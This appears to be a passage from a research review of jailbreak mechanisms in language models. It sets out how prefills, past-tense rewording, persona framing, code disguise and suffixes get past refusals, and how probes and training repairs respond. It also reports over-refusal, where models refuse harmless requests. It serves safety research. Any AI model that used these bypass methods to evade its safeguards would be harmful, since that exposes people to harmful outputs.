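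These results have limited bearing on safety. On 53 of the 60 questions, the models refused because they lacked grounds for an opinion rather than because of a risk of harm. When Jordan tested the technique on requests from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused, it produced no significant gain in any model.

### The same request in different words

If refusals depend on familiar wording, a paraphrase should sometimes change whether a model refuses, even when it adds no argument or social cue. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) looked for this by generating five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts, which produced a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts. For every prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had accepted and scored how strongly the refusal conflicted with them.

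By their measure, 50.1 per cent of Llama 2 13B's refusals strongly contradicted its treatment of similar prompts. The figure was 29.7 per cent for OpenAI's o3, 6.1 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.4 per cent for Qwen 3 8B. How often a model refuses is a poor guide to how consistently it refuses. Mistral 7B refused almost exactly as many prompts as Qwen 3 8B, just under 5 per cent, but 40.9 per cent of its refusals were contradictory.

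The method probably exaggerates these differences. A conflict counted as strong if its score was at least 0.75, and the models' average scores all lay between 0.67 and 0.75, so a small difference in the average could greatly change the share of conflicts counted as strong. The accepted prompts were similar to the refused one, but not necessarily paraphrases of it. All the prompts were also harmless, so the study measures inconsistent false refusals, not how often a paraphrase gets a model to answer a harmful request.

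Anonto and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's refusals were more consistent for prompts that looked riskier. When a paraphrase looked low in risk and closely matched the original in meaning and wording, 59.4 per cent of the model's refusals were contradictory. The figure was 27.8 per cent when the paraphrase looked risky and shared fewer words with the original. This may be because risky wording gives the model a clear cue, and without that cue its decision depends on less relevant details.

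Training experiments show how harmless wording can become such a cue. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed only the harmful part of harmful requests from a safety training set, leaving harmless requests in much the same words. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6 per cent of these before safety training and 71.4 per cent after it, even though the training also included ordinary helpful answers. The refusal rate fell to 45.4 per cent as the researchers reworded the harmless requests to be less like the originals. A model responding only to harm should have refused almost none of the harmless requests.

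The wording of the training answers also affects what a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on the same harmful requests but varied the answers. When the answers opened with a stock refusal phrase, Llama-3.1-8B later complied with 39 and 41 per cent of the requests in two sets of harmless requests designed to look dangerous. When the answers contained only the explanation, it complied with 71 and 60 per cent, and still complied with no more than 6 per cent of harmful requests. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrases made the model rely more on surface cues.

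Both experiments show that familiar wording can be enough to cause a refusal. This explains jailbreaks only if models also stop refusing harmful requests when that wording is gone. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that putting harmful requests in the past tense often got past the refusals of leading models of the time.

The future tense worked less well than the past tense, which is evidence against the idea that any unfamiliar form can get past a refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two possible reasons. Training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about the past as more innocent. Changing the tense can also change the meaning, because a question about what people once did can be a real request for history. Reasoning summaries from OpenAI's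 o1 models support the second reason. Some describe a question as potentially harmful but then treat it as historical, and the model answers it.

Further training removed this weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers trained it to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, and it then refused past-tense versions of 50 others. But the mildest training that removed the weakness completely also raised refusals of borderline harmless requests from 3 to 22 per cent. The model had learned to refuse more past-tense questions without learning to reliably tell the harmful ones from the rest.

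### When the context would justify an answer

A model that complies with a reworded request may also have responded reasonably to false information. A pharmacist and a poisoner might ask the same question about a dangerous dose, and the model cannot check who is asking, so it has to rely on the text. If the stated context would make an answer appropriate, the failure comes from the false information and not necessarily from the model's values.

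Suppose an answer does one unit of good when an honest person asks and 50 units of harm when a malicious person does. Answering is worthwhile only if honest askers outnumber malicious ones by more than 50 to 1. If the actual ratio is 20 to 1, the model should refuse a request that gives no reason. Now suppose that 30 per cent of honest askers mention a particular professional reason and only 10 per cent of malicious askers do. Among people who give that reason, the ratio is 60 to 1, so answering is sensible.

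This policy stops working once attackers learn about it. If 90 per cent of malicious askers start giving the same reason, the ratio among those who give it drops to about 7 to 1, and the model should refuse again. A cue can therefore count in a request's favour until it becomes a known trick, and against it afterwards. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when a model detects a persuasion tactic. They compare this to people's resistance to manipulation, but it would also be a reasonable response to evidence of bad intent.

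If persuasion works by misleading the model's judgement, information about whether a request is legitimate should matter most. The persuasion results only partly fit this prediction. Social proof, which can suggest that a request is ordinary coursework, raised compliance by 19 points. Liking and reciprocity, which use praise and favours, give almost no information about how someone will use an answer, and they raised compliance by only 7 points each. But scarcity added 9 points, although a time limit is no better as evidence of good intentions, and unity added 22, although a claim of shared identity is easy to invent.

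Jordan found clearer signs that models respond to the likely use of an answer. Jordan started with 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, which the models had refused on some tries and answered on others. Jordan then rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions on all four tries, compared with about 29 expected if the change had made no difference. If the models had refused certain topics regardless of the request, they should have kept refusing many of the new versions.

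However, the original requests came from sets of harmless and controversial prompts, not clearly harmful ones. The new versions also changed both the wording and the kind of answer requested. Jordan notes that the study still needs a control that rewords each request but asks for the same thing, to show how much of the effect came from the wording alone.

### Telling the explanations apart

Current evidence supports several explanations, and they make some different predictions.

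| Explanation | What should change the answer most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Any wording far from the training examples | Neutral rewordings have no effect, but persuasive ones do |
| Social habits from human text | Cues that influence people | The same cues have no effect on base models |
| Helpfulness outweighs caution | Anything that makes refusing seem less helpful | The effect is just as large for very dangerous requests |
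| Misled judgement | Facts that would make the request legitimate | Irrelevant pressure works equally well |

Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text that people defer to experts and return favours, and that human feedback then rewards polite, cooperative answers. Repeating the matched persuasion prompts on base models would help show which matters more. If human text is the main source of the effect, persuasion cues should already make a helpful reply more likely in a base model, whereas an effect that appears only after further training more likely comes from the feedback. This test would need open models, because the three in the study are commercial systems whose base versions are not public.

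Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if it reads that a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This suggests that the model is following social habits rather than simply tending to follow any recommendation, though the interview gives no figures.

A second experiment could add different sentences to the same request: a relevant but false reason, social pressure with no relevant information, or neutral text in an equally unusual style. Each version should appear in many wordings, since the control prompts in the persuasion studies varied so much. The requests should range from mildly to extremely harmful and include some that the model firmly refuses. If only the false reason worked, that would support the idea that persuasion misleads the model's judgement. If the neutral text worked just as well, the better explanation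 would be that refusal depends on familiar wording.

Persuasion might work because it misleads the model about the harm, or because the model's helpfulness outweighs its caution. These explanations are hard to tell apart by varying the harm, because both predict that persuasion should work less well as the harm increases. Telling the model that the stated context is false would help separate them, since a misled model should go back to refusing, while one that gives too much weight to helpfulness might continue to comply. Their internal representations should also differ, because a misled model should represent the reworded request as less harmful, whereas a model that gives too much weight to helpfulness should still represent the harm and answer anyway.

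## Does the model still recognise harm when it complies?

A model that gives a harmful answer may have missed the harm in the request, or detected it and helped anyway. These two cases should produce different activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token, so researchers search the activations for signs of harm and refusal. The evidence is fairly clear for prefills, which don't change how the model processes the request. For semantic attacks, the results depend on the attack and on how researchers measure the activations.

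### Reading a concept from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. They run the model on many harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at one layer and one token, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. If $h$ is the list of activations, a common kind of probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

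where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A value of $p$ near 1 means that the activations resemble those of the harmful examples. The language model itself does not change.

A direction is simpler still. Researchers average the activations over each set and subtract:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (2, 0), so only the first number separates the two sets. A new request with activations (2.8, 5) is close to the harmful average along $r$, because the second number doesn't affect its position in that direction.

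A direction's meaning depends on the sets of examples used to compute it. If the harmful examples were all about chemistry and the harmless ones about cooking, $r$ would partly track chemistry. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares requests that a model refused with requests that it did not, whereas many other studies compare harmful requests with harmless ones. An aligned model refuses most harmful requests, so the two methods can give similar directions, but in a successful jailbreak the request is harmful and the model does not refuse it.

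A probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. To find out whether the direction the probe finds affects behaviour, researchers have to add it to the activations or remove it while the model runs, and check whether the answers change.

### From one refusal direction to several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and took the difference between the two averages as a candidate direction. They did this at every layer and for each template token between the instruction and the answer. For each model, they kept the candidate that changed refusals most while affecting other behaviour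 least.

Removing that one direction stopped the models from refusing most of a separate set of harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

The yoga answer leaves open what the direction represents. Adding it might have triggered a refusal, which the model then justified in the usual words, or it might have made the model represent yoga as dangerous. Arditi and colleagues call it a refusal direction because of its effect, but say it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

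The researchers also examined one machine-optimised suffix on one small model. The suffix reduced the refusal signal to about its level for a harmless request, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The parts of the network that normally contribute most to the signal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

Later work found that refusal is more complex than the earlier paper's title implies. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They required that adding more of a direction make refusals more likely, and that removing it stop refusals but leave harmless answers unchanged. Many directions met these requirements, and some of them form a cone, in which any positive mixture of a few basic directions also controls refusal.

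Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. Because later layers are nonlinear, removing one direction can change how strongly the other appears in them. They therefore set a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the other unaffected throughout the network, and still found several directions that passed. This narrows the earlier result. Removing one direction can be enough to disable refusal, but refusal doesn't depend on only one.

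Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 of them and found that safety refusals are more similar to one another than to refusals of tasks that the model cannot do or that the user has specified poorly. Yet adding any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, so they seem to share a common mechanism.

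*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template that follows it. The paper then examines mistakes the model made without any jailbreak, both harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused.

At the end of the instruction, harmful requests the model had answered lay closer to other harmful requests, but at the end of the template they lay closer to requests it had accepted. Harmless requests it had refused showed the opposite pattern. The end of the instruction therefore seems to encode whether a request is harmful, and the end of the template whether the model will refuse it.

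This pattern could also be explained if the second position encodes a revised, mistaken judgement of harm. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each harmless instruction, worded so that the model would say yes if the request could cause harm and no if it could not. Saying yes therefore no longer meant judging the request harmless. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction mostly left it at no, even though the same direction makes a model refuse when it is asked to carry out the instruction.

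The experiment distinguishes the two directions by their effects as well as their positions. It also suggests an answer to the yoga puzzle. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. The model therefore probably had not come to treat yoga as dangerous, and the reason it gave may just have been a common way to finish a refusal.

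Zhao and colleagues also trained models to accept harmful instructions, and the harm signal hardly changed. That fits Qi and colleagues' finding that six training updates removed most of a model's refusals. Training that brief could plausibly break the link between recognising harm and refusing without erasing the recognition.

### What a prefill leaves in place

A prefill cannot change the model's activations on the request, because each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. It also comes after the template's closing tokens, so it leaves the signal that Zhao and colleagues associate with refusal unchanged. So even when a prefill works, the model has already computed whatever it would have computed before an ordinary refusal.

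The architecture therefore guarantees that the reading stays stable, so no experiment is needed to show it. Kwon did have to measure whether the models represented these requests as harmful at all. Kwon trained a probe on plain harmful and harmless requests, using the activations at the last token before the answer, and then applied a prefill.

| Model | Refusals without the prefill (%) | Refusals with it (%) | Mean harm score of requests the model complied with |
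|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 3 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98 | 5 | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63 | 0 | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100 | 0 | 0.907 |

On the first model, harmless requests scored 0.055 on average. The models therefore complied with requests that their activations clearly indicated were harmful, as the recognition-without-control view predicts. Kwon also points out that the scores for these requests match those for the requests the models refused, but this adds little because the refused requests are harmful requests without the prefill, so the comparison is largely between the same requests under two conditions.

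A weaker prefill gave a better test, because the model then refused 41 requests and complied with 29. When a refused request was compared with one the model complied with, the refused request had the higher harm score 63 to 72 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, against 50 per cent by chance. The length of the request and the number of alarming words barely predicted whether the model would refuse. With only 70 requests this is moderate evidence, but it suggests that recognising harm does influence the answer and that a strong prefill overwhelms that influence.

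Kwon then tried to restore refusals by adding the harm direction to the activations of the answer, over a window covering the prefill and the 18 tokens after it. Adding the direction to the first half of this window restored refusals on 42 per cent of requests, about the same as adding it to the whole window (41 per cent). Adding it to the second half restored refusals on 6 per cent, even at double strength.

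Pushing activations in any direction might disturb the prefill enough to bring some refusals back, so these figures should be compared with a baseline. In a separate test on new requests, pushing in the harm direction restored refusals on 42 per cent, while pushing in random directions by the same amount restored them on 13 per cent. About 29 percentage points of the effect depended on the direction itself. Replacing the full activations at the start of the answer with those of an average harmful request restored every refusal, but using those of an average harmless request did too, so the effect of this larger intervention was not specific to harmful requests.

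The "first half of the response" ends only about seven tokens after the prefill. Adding the direction just to the tokens the model generated itself restored at most 3 per cent of refusals, so the intervention worked mainly by changing how the model represented the prefill.

Adding a fuller signal worked better. Kwon measured the average difference between the model's activations early in refusals and early in compliant answers, then added it to the activations early in answers that followed a prefill. This restored refusals on 74 per cent of new harmful requests, while adding a random direction restored none. For harmless requests with a prefill, refusals rose only from 12 to 18 per cent. The state that produces a refusal evidently includes more than a harm signal.

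### Suppressed refusal or ordinary continuation?

A prefill might work by suppressing a safety mechanism, or the model might just continue the text it was given. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon blocked the attention links from the first generated tokens back to the prefill. As a control, Kwon blocked links of about the same total weight to other parts of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers with harmful content.

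| Model | Nothing blocked | Links to the prefill blocked | Other links blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, aligned | 51 | 18 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64 | 25 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68 | 30 | 66 |

The base models had no safety training, so they had no trained refusal mechanism for the prefill to suppress. Their harmful answers depended on the prefill in the same way as the aligned model's. Most of the effect must therefore come from ordinary text continuation, the autoregressive consistency that Lyu and colleagues describe.

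Safety training mattered mainly once the links were gone. The aligned model then refused 24 per cent of requests, up from 3 per cent, and moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. This mirrors the experiment in which Qi and colleagues gave base models the opening of a refusal. In both kinds of model, the first few words determine how the answer continues, and safety training changes how the model answers when nothing else has determined this.

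Blocking these links does not affect the activations of the last prefill token, from which the model generates its first new token. The experiment therefore shows how a prefill continues to influence the answer, but not how that influence begins.

Kwon is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, and most of the experiments used small models. Two larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, also complied after a prefill while registering the harm, but they still refused 24 and 15 per cent of requests respectively. On the aligned 7-billion-parameter model, blocking the links reduced harmful content but did not clearly restore refusals. The architecture guarantees that a prefill leaves the model's reading of the request unchanged, but a much larger model might not comply as readily after one.

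### Three ways to reword a request

Rewording a request changes the model's input, so nothing in the architecture guarantees that the model will still recognise the harm. As groundwork for a training method, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this recognition under three families of attack: persona framing, where the attacker asks the model to play a character; semantic rewriting, which paraphrases the request; and code disguise, which presents it as a programming task.

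They computed harm and refusal directions at the two positions Zhao and colleagues identified, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They computed a second pair from the first 32 tokens of answers, to track what happens while the model writes. The table shows the pattern for successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Type of request | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
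|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona framing | High | Low | High |
| Semantic rewriting | Below that of harmless requests | High | High |
| Code disguise | Low | Low | Moderate |

Persona framing is the clearest example of a semantic jailbreak where the model recognised the harm but the usual refusal signal did not follow. Code disguise looks more like a failure to recognise the harm, at least until the model had started answering.

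Semantic rewriting is harder to explain. Chua and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases resemble educational material, which would account for the low harm signal. But the model complied despite a high refusal signal, which should not happen if that signal determines the outcome. Their summary, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt, therefore fits only the other two attack families.

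The pattern was also less distinct in the second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, where persona framing and semantic rewriting both left moderate to high levels of both signals. Persona framing was closer to a direct harmful request. Only code disguise gave similar results in the two models. The clear contrast between persona framing and semantic rewriting may therefore be specific to Llama.

Chua and colleagues conclude that a model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it missed the harm in the request. This is plausible, but they derived their harm direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with harmless answers to other questions, so the two sets differ in topic as well as harm. A high reading could mean only that the text is about explosives, as a safety manual might also be. Comparing harmful and harmless answers on the same topics would be a stronger test.

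### Do semantic attacks share a mechanism?

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a mechanism shared by 25 types of jailbreak, using 352 harmful prompts. They tested four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all now old. In most of these models, successful attacks lowered the harm signal at the end of the request. The effect was strongest in Vicuna 13B and much weaker in MPT 7B.

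However, the attacks that lowered the signal most, which hid the request among unrelated writing tasks, were not the ones that succeeded most often. One persona attack on Qwen1.5 14B lowered the signal comparatively little and still worked on nearly every prompt. Lowering the signal is therefore unlikely to be the only way an attack succeeds. Ball and colleagues call their evidence correlational and suggest that a model may sometimes recognise the harm but comply because its tendency to follow instructions is stronger.

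Ball and colleagues measured the harmfulness signal at the tag that closes the user's instruction. Zhao and colleagues later found that the tokens after the instruction mainly reflect whether the model will refuse, so part of the measured drop may be a drop in the refusal signal. Ball and colleagues anticipated this problem and repeated the analysis with an average over all the tokens of the request. The drop became smaller in every model except MPT 7B, as we would expect if the closing tag had mixed the two signals.

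In another experiment, Ball and colleagues computed a direction for each type of jailbreak by comparing the model's activations on the same requests with and without the jailbreak. Subtracting one type's direction usually stopped other types as well. The average success rate fell from 100 per cent to between 0 and 14 per cent, depending on the direction and the model, whereas subtracting a random direction left it at 57 to 71 per cent. They conclude that the attacks share a common component, even though some rely on role-play and others on strings of meaningless characters.

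Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, seem to have found no universal feature that predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed. They collected 10,800 attempts based on 35 techniques and trained probes on five open models to predict which attempts would work. On techniques the probes had seen, they were right at least 70 per cent of the time, and over 80 per cent for three of the models. On a technique left out of training, mean accuracy was typically below 70 per cent, and many probes did worse than guessing. The researchers did not find a universal feature with nonlinear probes either, although interventions based on those probes changed the models' behaviour more reliably.

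The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The directions in Ball and colleagues' study separate requests with a jailbreak from requests without one. In Kirch and colleagues' comparison of techniques, every attempt contained a jailbreak, and the probes had to separate successful attempts from failed ones. Attacks could share a component that makes refusal less likely, such as a long set of instructions around the request, while other features determine whether a particular attempt works. Subtracting the shared component would then stop many attacks, but detecting it wouldn't predict which attacks succeed.

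Neither study directly measures how often a model recognises harm under a semantic attack, but Zhao and colleagues come closer, with a classifier that uses only the model's harm signal. For successful jailbreaks in general, they found that the refusal signal was low but the harm signal stayed high for some types. On persuasive prompts that the model Qwen2 had not refused, the classifier was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe requests.

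The persuasion experiments left open whether persuasion misleads the model about the harm or something else outweighs the harm signal. If the model had been misled, the signal should have been low, but it was not for about three quarters of these prompts, which favours the second explanation. This doesn't show that the same holds for the results of Meincke and colleagues, because they used different prompts and the figure describes a single older model.

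### Why refusal can change while recognition stays the same

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give a mathematical account of cases like persona framing. Suppose that small changes to a request affect the model's reading of harm only if they have some component in a set of directions $U$. Let $g$ be the direction of change that raises the refusal signal fastest. The part of $g$ that has no effect on the harm reading is

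$$R = P_{U^{\perp}}\, g$$

where $P_{U^{\perp}}$ removes everything that lies in $U$. If $R$ is not zero, a small step against it lowers the refusal signal and leaves the reading of harm the same, to a first approximation.

As a toy case, suppose a request has two features, $a$ and $b$. The harm reading equals $a$, and the refusal signal equals $a + 0.5b$. Lowering $b$ by 2 lowers the refusal signal by 1 but leaves the harm reading unchanged. Preventing this kind of bypass would require refusal to depend only on $a$. Chen and colleagues argue that preventing every such bypass in a real network would put demands on the same components that produce ordinary helpful answers, so safety and usefulness would compete under their assumptions.

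The theory treats a request as something that can vary continuously, whereas a real attacker has to choose whole tokens. It also assumes that the model's reading of harm stays the same as the request changes. That assumption fits persona framing on Llama-3.1-8B, but not code disguise or semantic rewriting, where the reading changed. So the theory shows how a model could recognise harm and still comply, but it doesn't show that most semantic attacks work this way.

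### How far to trust a probe

The main doubt about these comparisons is whether a probe still works on text unlike its training examples. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests from AdvBench, the benchmark used to train it, but only 0.49 to those from another benchmark, XSTest. When Kwon added a second source of harmful requests to the training set, the probe caught more of the XSTest requests, but it also flagged 64 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 12 per cent.

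This matters little for the prefill result, because the request is the same with and without the attack and comes from the benchmark used to build the probe. It matters a great deal for semantic attacks, which change the wording by design. Chua and colleagues also took their harmful prompts from AdvBench. When a request disguised as code gets a low harm reading, the model may have missed the harm, or it may represent the harm in a form that a direction based on plain requests doesn't pick up. A high reading on an unfamiliar prompt, as with persona framing, is more informative because it shows that the signal is still present after the wording changes.

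To reduce the doubt, researchers could show the disguised request to the same model in a separate conversation and ask whether answering it could cause harm. If the model answered yes, it would be able to recognise the harm, and the low reading would more likely be due to the probe or to the effect of having to carry out the task. Researchers could also raise the harm signal on such requests. If the model then refused, that would be evidence that the missing signal had contributed to its compliance.

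A direction in a model's activations can carry information about whether the model will refuse without controlling that decision. Using the requests from the weak prefill, Kwon looked for a direction that separated refusals from compliant answers. The best single direction ranked a refused request above an answered one about 73 per cent of the time, and a probe that used all the activations did so about 85 per cent. But adding a direction computed from the same contrast, at any strength, restored no refusals under the strong prefill.

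The harm direction has some control over refusal, but it is imprecise. When Kwon added it at every position, including those in the request, the best setting restored refusals on 83 per cent of harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40 per cent of harmless ones. Adding it only during the answer made the model refuse fewer harmless requests, probably because it didn't change how the model processed the request.

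Models can also refuse requests that the probe scores as low in harm. In Kwon's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, although their average harm score was only 0.23. It still refused all the harmful requests when alarming words were taken out. In a model with weaker refusals, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 59 per cent without such words and 66 per cent with them. Harm was therefore the main influence on refusal in these models, but alarming words could also trigger it, much as familiar wording did in the training experiments of Xue and colleagues.

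The output-pattern view is hard to reconcile with the evidence that harm readings predict some refusals and that adding the harm signal can restore others. Neither should happen if refusal depended only on familiar text. The recognition-without-control view fits prefills and persona framing well, but it doesn't explain attacks that seem to hide the harm from the model. A readable harm signal also doesn't show that the model values avoiding harm, since the model could represent harm accurately just because doing so helps it predict text.

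## Does a repair against one class protect against the other?

If structural and semantic attacks exploit the same weakness, training that removes it should protect a model against both. Researchers can test this by repairing one fault and seeing which attacks still work.

As a control, the experiment must also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, because a model that refuses everything resists every attack. In a comparison by Chua and colleagues, one existing training method reduced the scores of four semantic attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B almost to zero, but the model then refused every harmless request in two test sets.

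### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen shallow alignment with safety recovery examples. Each one consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that follows them abruptly. Training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

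The first term makes the refusal more likely after the harmful opening. Half of the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ and the model's own original answers $y'$ to keep ordinary behaviour the same. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 recovery examples to apply the method to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already aligned. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

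| Attack | Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |
| Optimised suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers, as intended. General usefulness fell only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 49.5 per cent of the time, down from 51.8 per cent.

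On HEx-PHI, the training cut the success of prefills by a factor of at least 12, sampling attacks by about 5 and suffixes by 2. Prefills and sampling attacks don't change the request, so these results suggest that the two attacks exploit the same weakness. A suffix can also change how the model processes the request, which may be why the repair helped less. Qi and colleagues did not test persuasion or any other rewording in natural language, so their results don't show whether semantic attacks exploit that weakness.

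A control experiment in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* counts against the idea that the gains came from extra training on ordinary refusals, which made up half of the recovery examples. Prefills of 25 tokens still succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time after Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary refusals, compared with 3.8 per cent after training on refusals that followed a harmful opening.

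### How far the repair reaches

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether the repair works when harmful text appears partway through a refusal instead of at the start. It helped much less there, so they designed a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on the cases it currently handles worst. For each harmful request, the method considers several places in a refusal where harmful text could interrupt it. It scores each interrupted answer $\tau$ by

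$$\Phi(\tau) = H(\tau) - R(\tau)$$

where $H$ is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful text and $R$ is that of the model's most likely way of restarting a refusal. Training then uses the interruption with the highest score and teaches the model to return to its refusal from there. The table shows how often Llama 2 gave a harmful answer, in per cent, when the harmful text was 50 tokens long.

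| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 9.0 | 22.3 |
| Adversarial training | 11.0 | 3.4 |

Even between two structural attacks, a repair for one gave only partial protection against the other. Adversarial training transferred better on Llama 2, but on Gemma 2 it protected against prefills less well than recovery training at every length tested. Protection also depended on the length of the harmful text. All the recovery training in this study used 50 tokens of harmful text, and on Llama 3.1 prefills succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time at that length but 20.6 per cent at 75 tokens.

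Zhang and colleagues tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 with prefills of 500 tokens. It refused 47 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the test set, while the original model almost never did. But only 50 steps of ordinary instruction training on harmless data cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90 to 10 per cent.

The same study tested recovery training against rewording, which Qi and colleagues did not do. On 50 harmful requests, an automated paraphrasing attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time on the original Gemma 2 and 94 per cent after recovery training. The difference is one request, so the repair had no visible effect. On Llama 2, recovery training made the model more robust to attacks on the request but also increased over-refusal.

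A successful semantic attack ends with the model writing harmful text, which recovery examples train it to stop doing. If Gemma 2 had learned to stop whenever its answer became harmful, it should have stopped during these attacks too. The recovery examples that Qi and colleagues describe pair a plainly worded harmful request with a harmful opening, so the model may have learned to stop only when both are present. This explanation is untested, but it follows from the output-pattern view.

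A defence that doesn't change the model's weights had a similar limit. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, added example exchanges to the prompt. In these examples, the answer starts agreeably and then turns to a refusal with a word such as "however". On Vicuna 7B, an older open model, this cut the success rate of a prefill attack from 90 to 10 per cent on one benchmark. When the attack combined the prefill with a persona or with instructions that discourage refusal, it still succeeded 72 to 78 per cent of the time. The defence worked better on Falcon 7B, where the combined attacks succeeded 4 to 30 per cent of the time.

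The examples also made most of the models, large and small, refuse many more harmless requests. Xue and colleagues suggest that sentences that agree and then reverse course are too rare in models' training text.

Lyu and colleagues' results seem to give more support to the idea of a shared weakness. In tests on 200 harmful requests, adversarial training reduced the success rate of suffixes on Llama 2 from 34.5 to 2.5 per cent, and the rates of two automated rewriting attacks from 7.5 and 5.5 per cent to 1.0 per cent each. However, the rewriting attacks had worked on only 15 and 11 requests before the training. The comparison also lacks the control with plain refusals, so any additional refusal training might have produced the improvement. The main results do not include over-refusal, which would help to show whether the model had become better at targeting its refusals or only more cautious.

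### Checking the answer as it grows

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, Any-Depth Alignment, builds on their finding that a model often refuses if the marker that opens the assistant's turn appears again partway through a harmful answer. One version pauses the answer at regular intervals, inserts the marker into a copy of the text and lets the model continue the copy for up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses there, the software stops the real answer. The other version applies a probe to the activations at the inserted marker instead of generating extra text.

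With 500-token prefills on Gemma 2, the first version refused 79 to 94 per cent of the time and the probe at least 99.7 per cent. The probe also cut the success rate of four attacks on the request, one using suffixes and three using paraphrases, from above 50 per cent to 2 per cent. It wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are designed to sound dangerous. That figure appears to include only the probe's own mistakes, since the model by itself refused 14.0 per cent of the same requests.

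This defence works against both classes, but that is poor evidence that they exploit the same weakness. Every successful attack produces a harmful answer, so any accurate check of the answer, even by a separate filter program, will catch both kinds, whatever made the model comply.

The results are more informative about recognition. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart using the activations just before the answer, but became easier to separate at the inserted marker as the answer grew. Gemma 2 therefore carried usable information about harm while it was complying, as the recognition-without-control view predicts. The probe made up for the weak link between that information and the answer without repairing the link in the model itself.

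### Repairs aimed at the request

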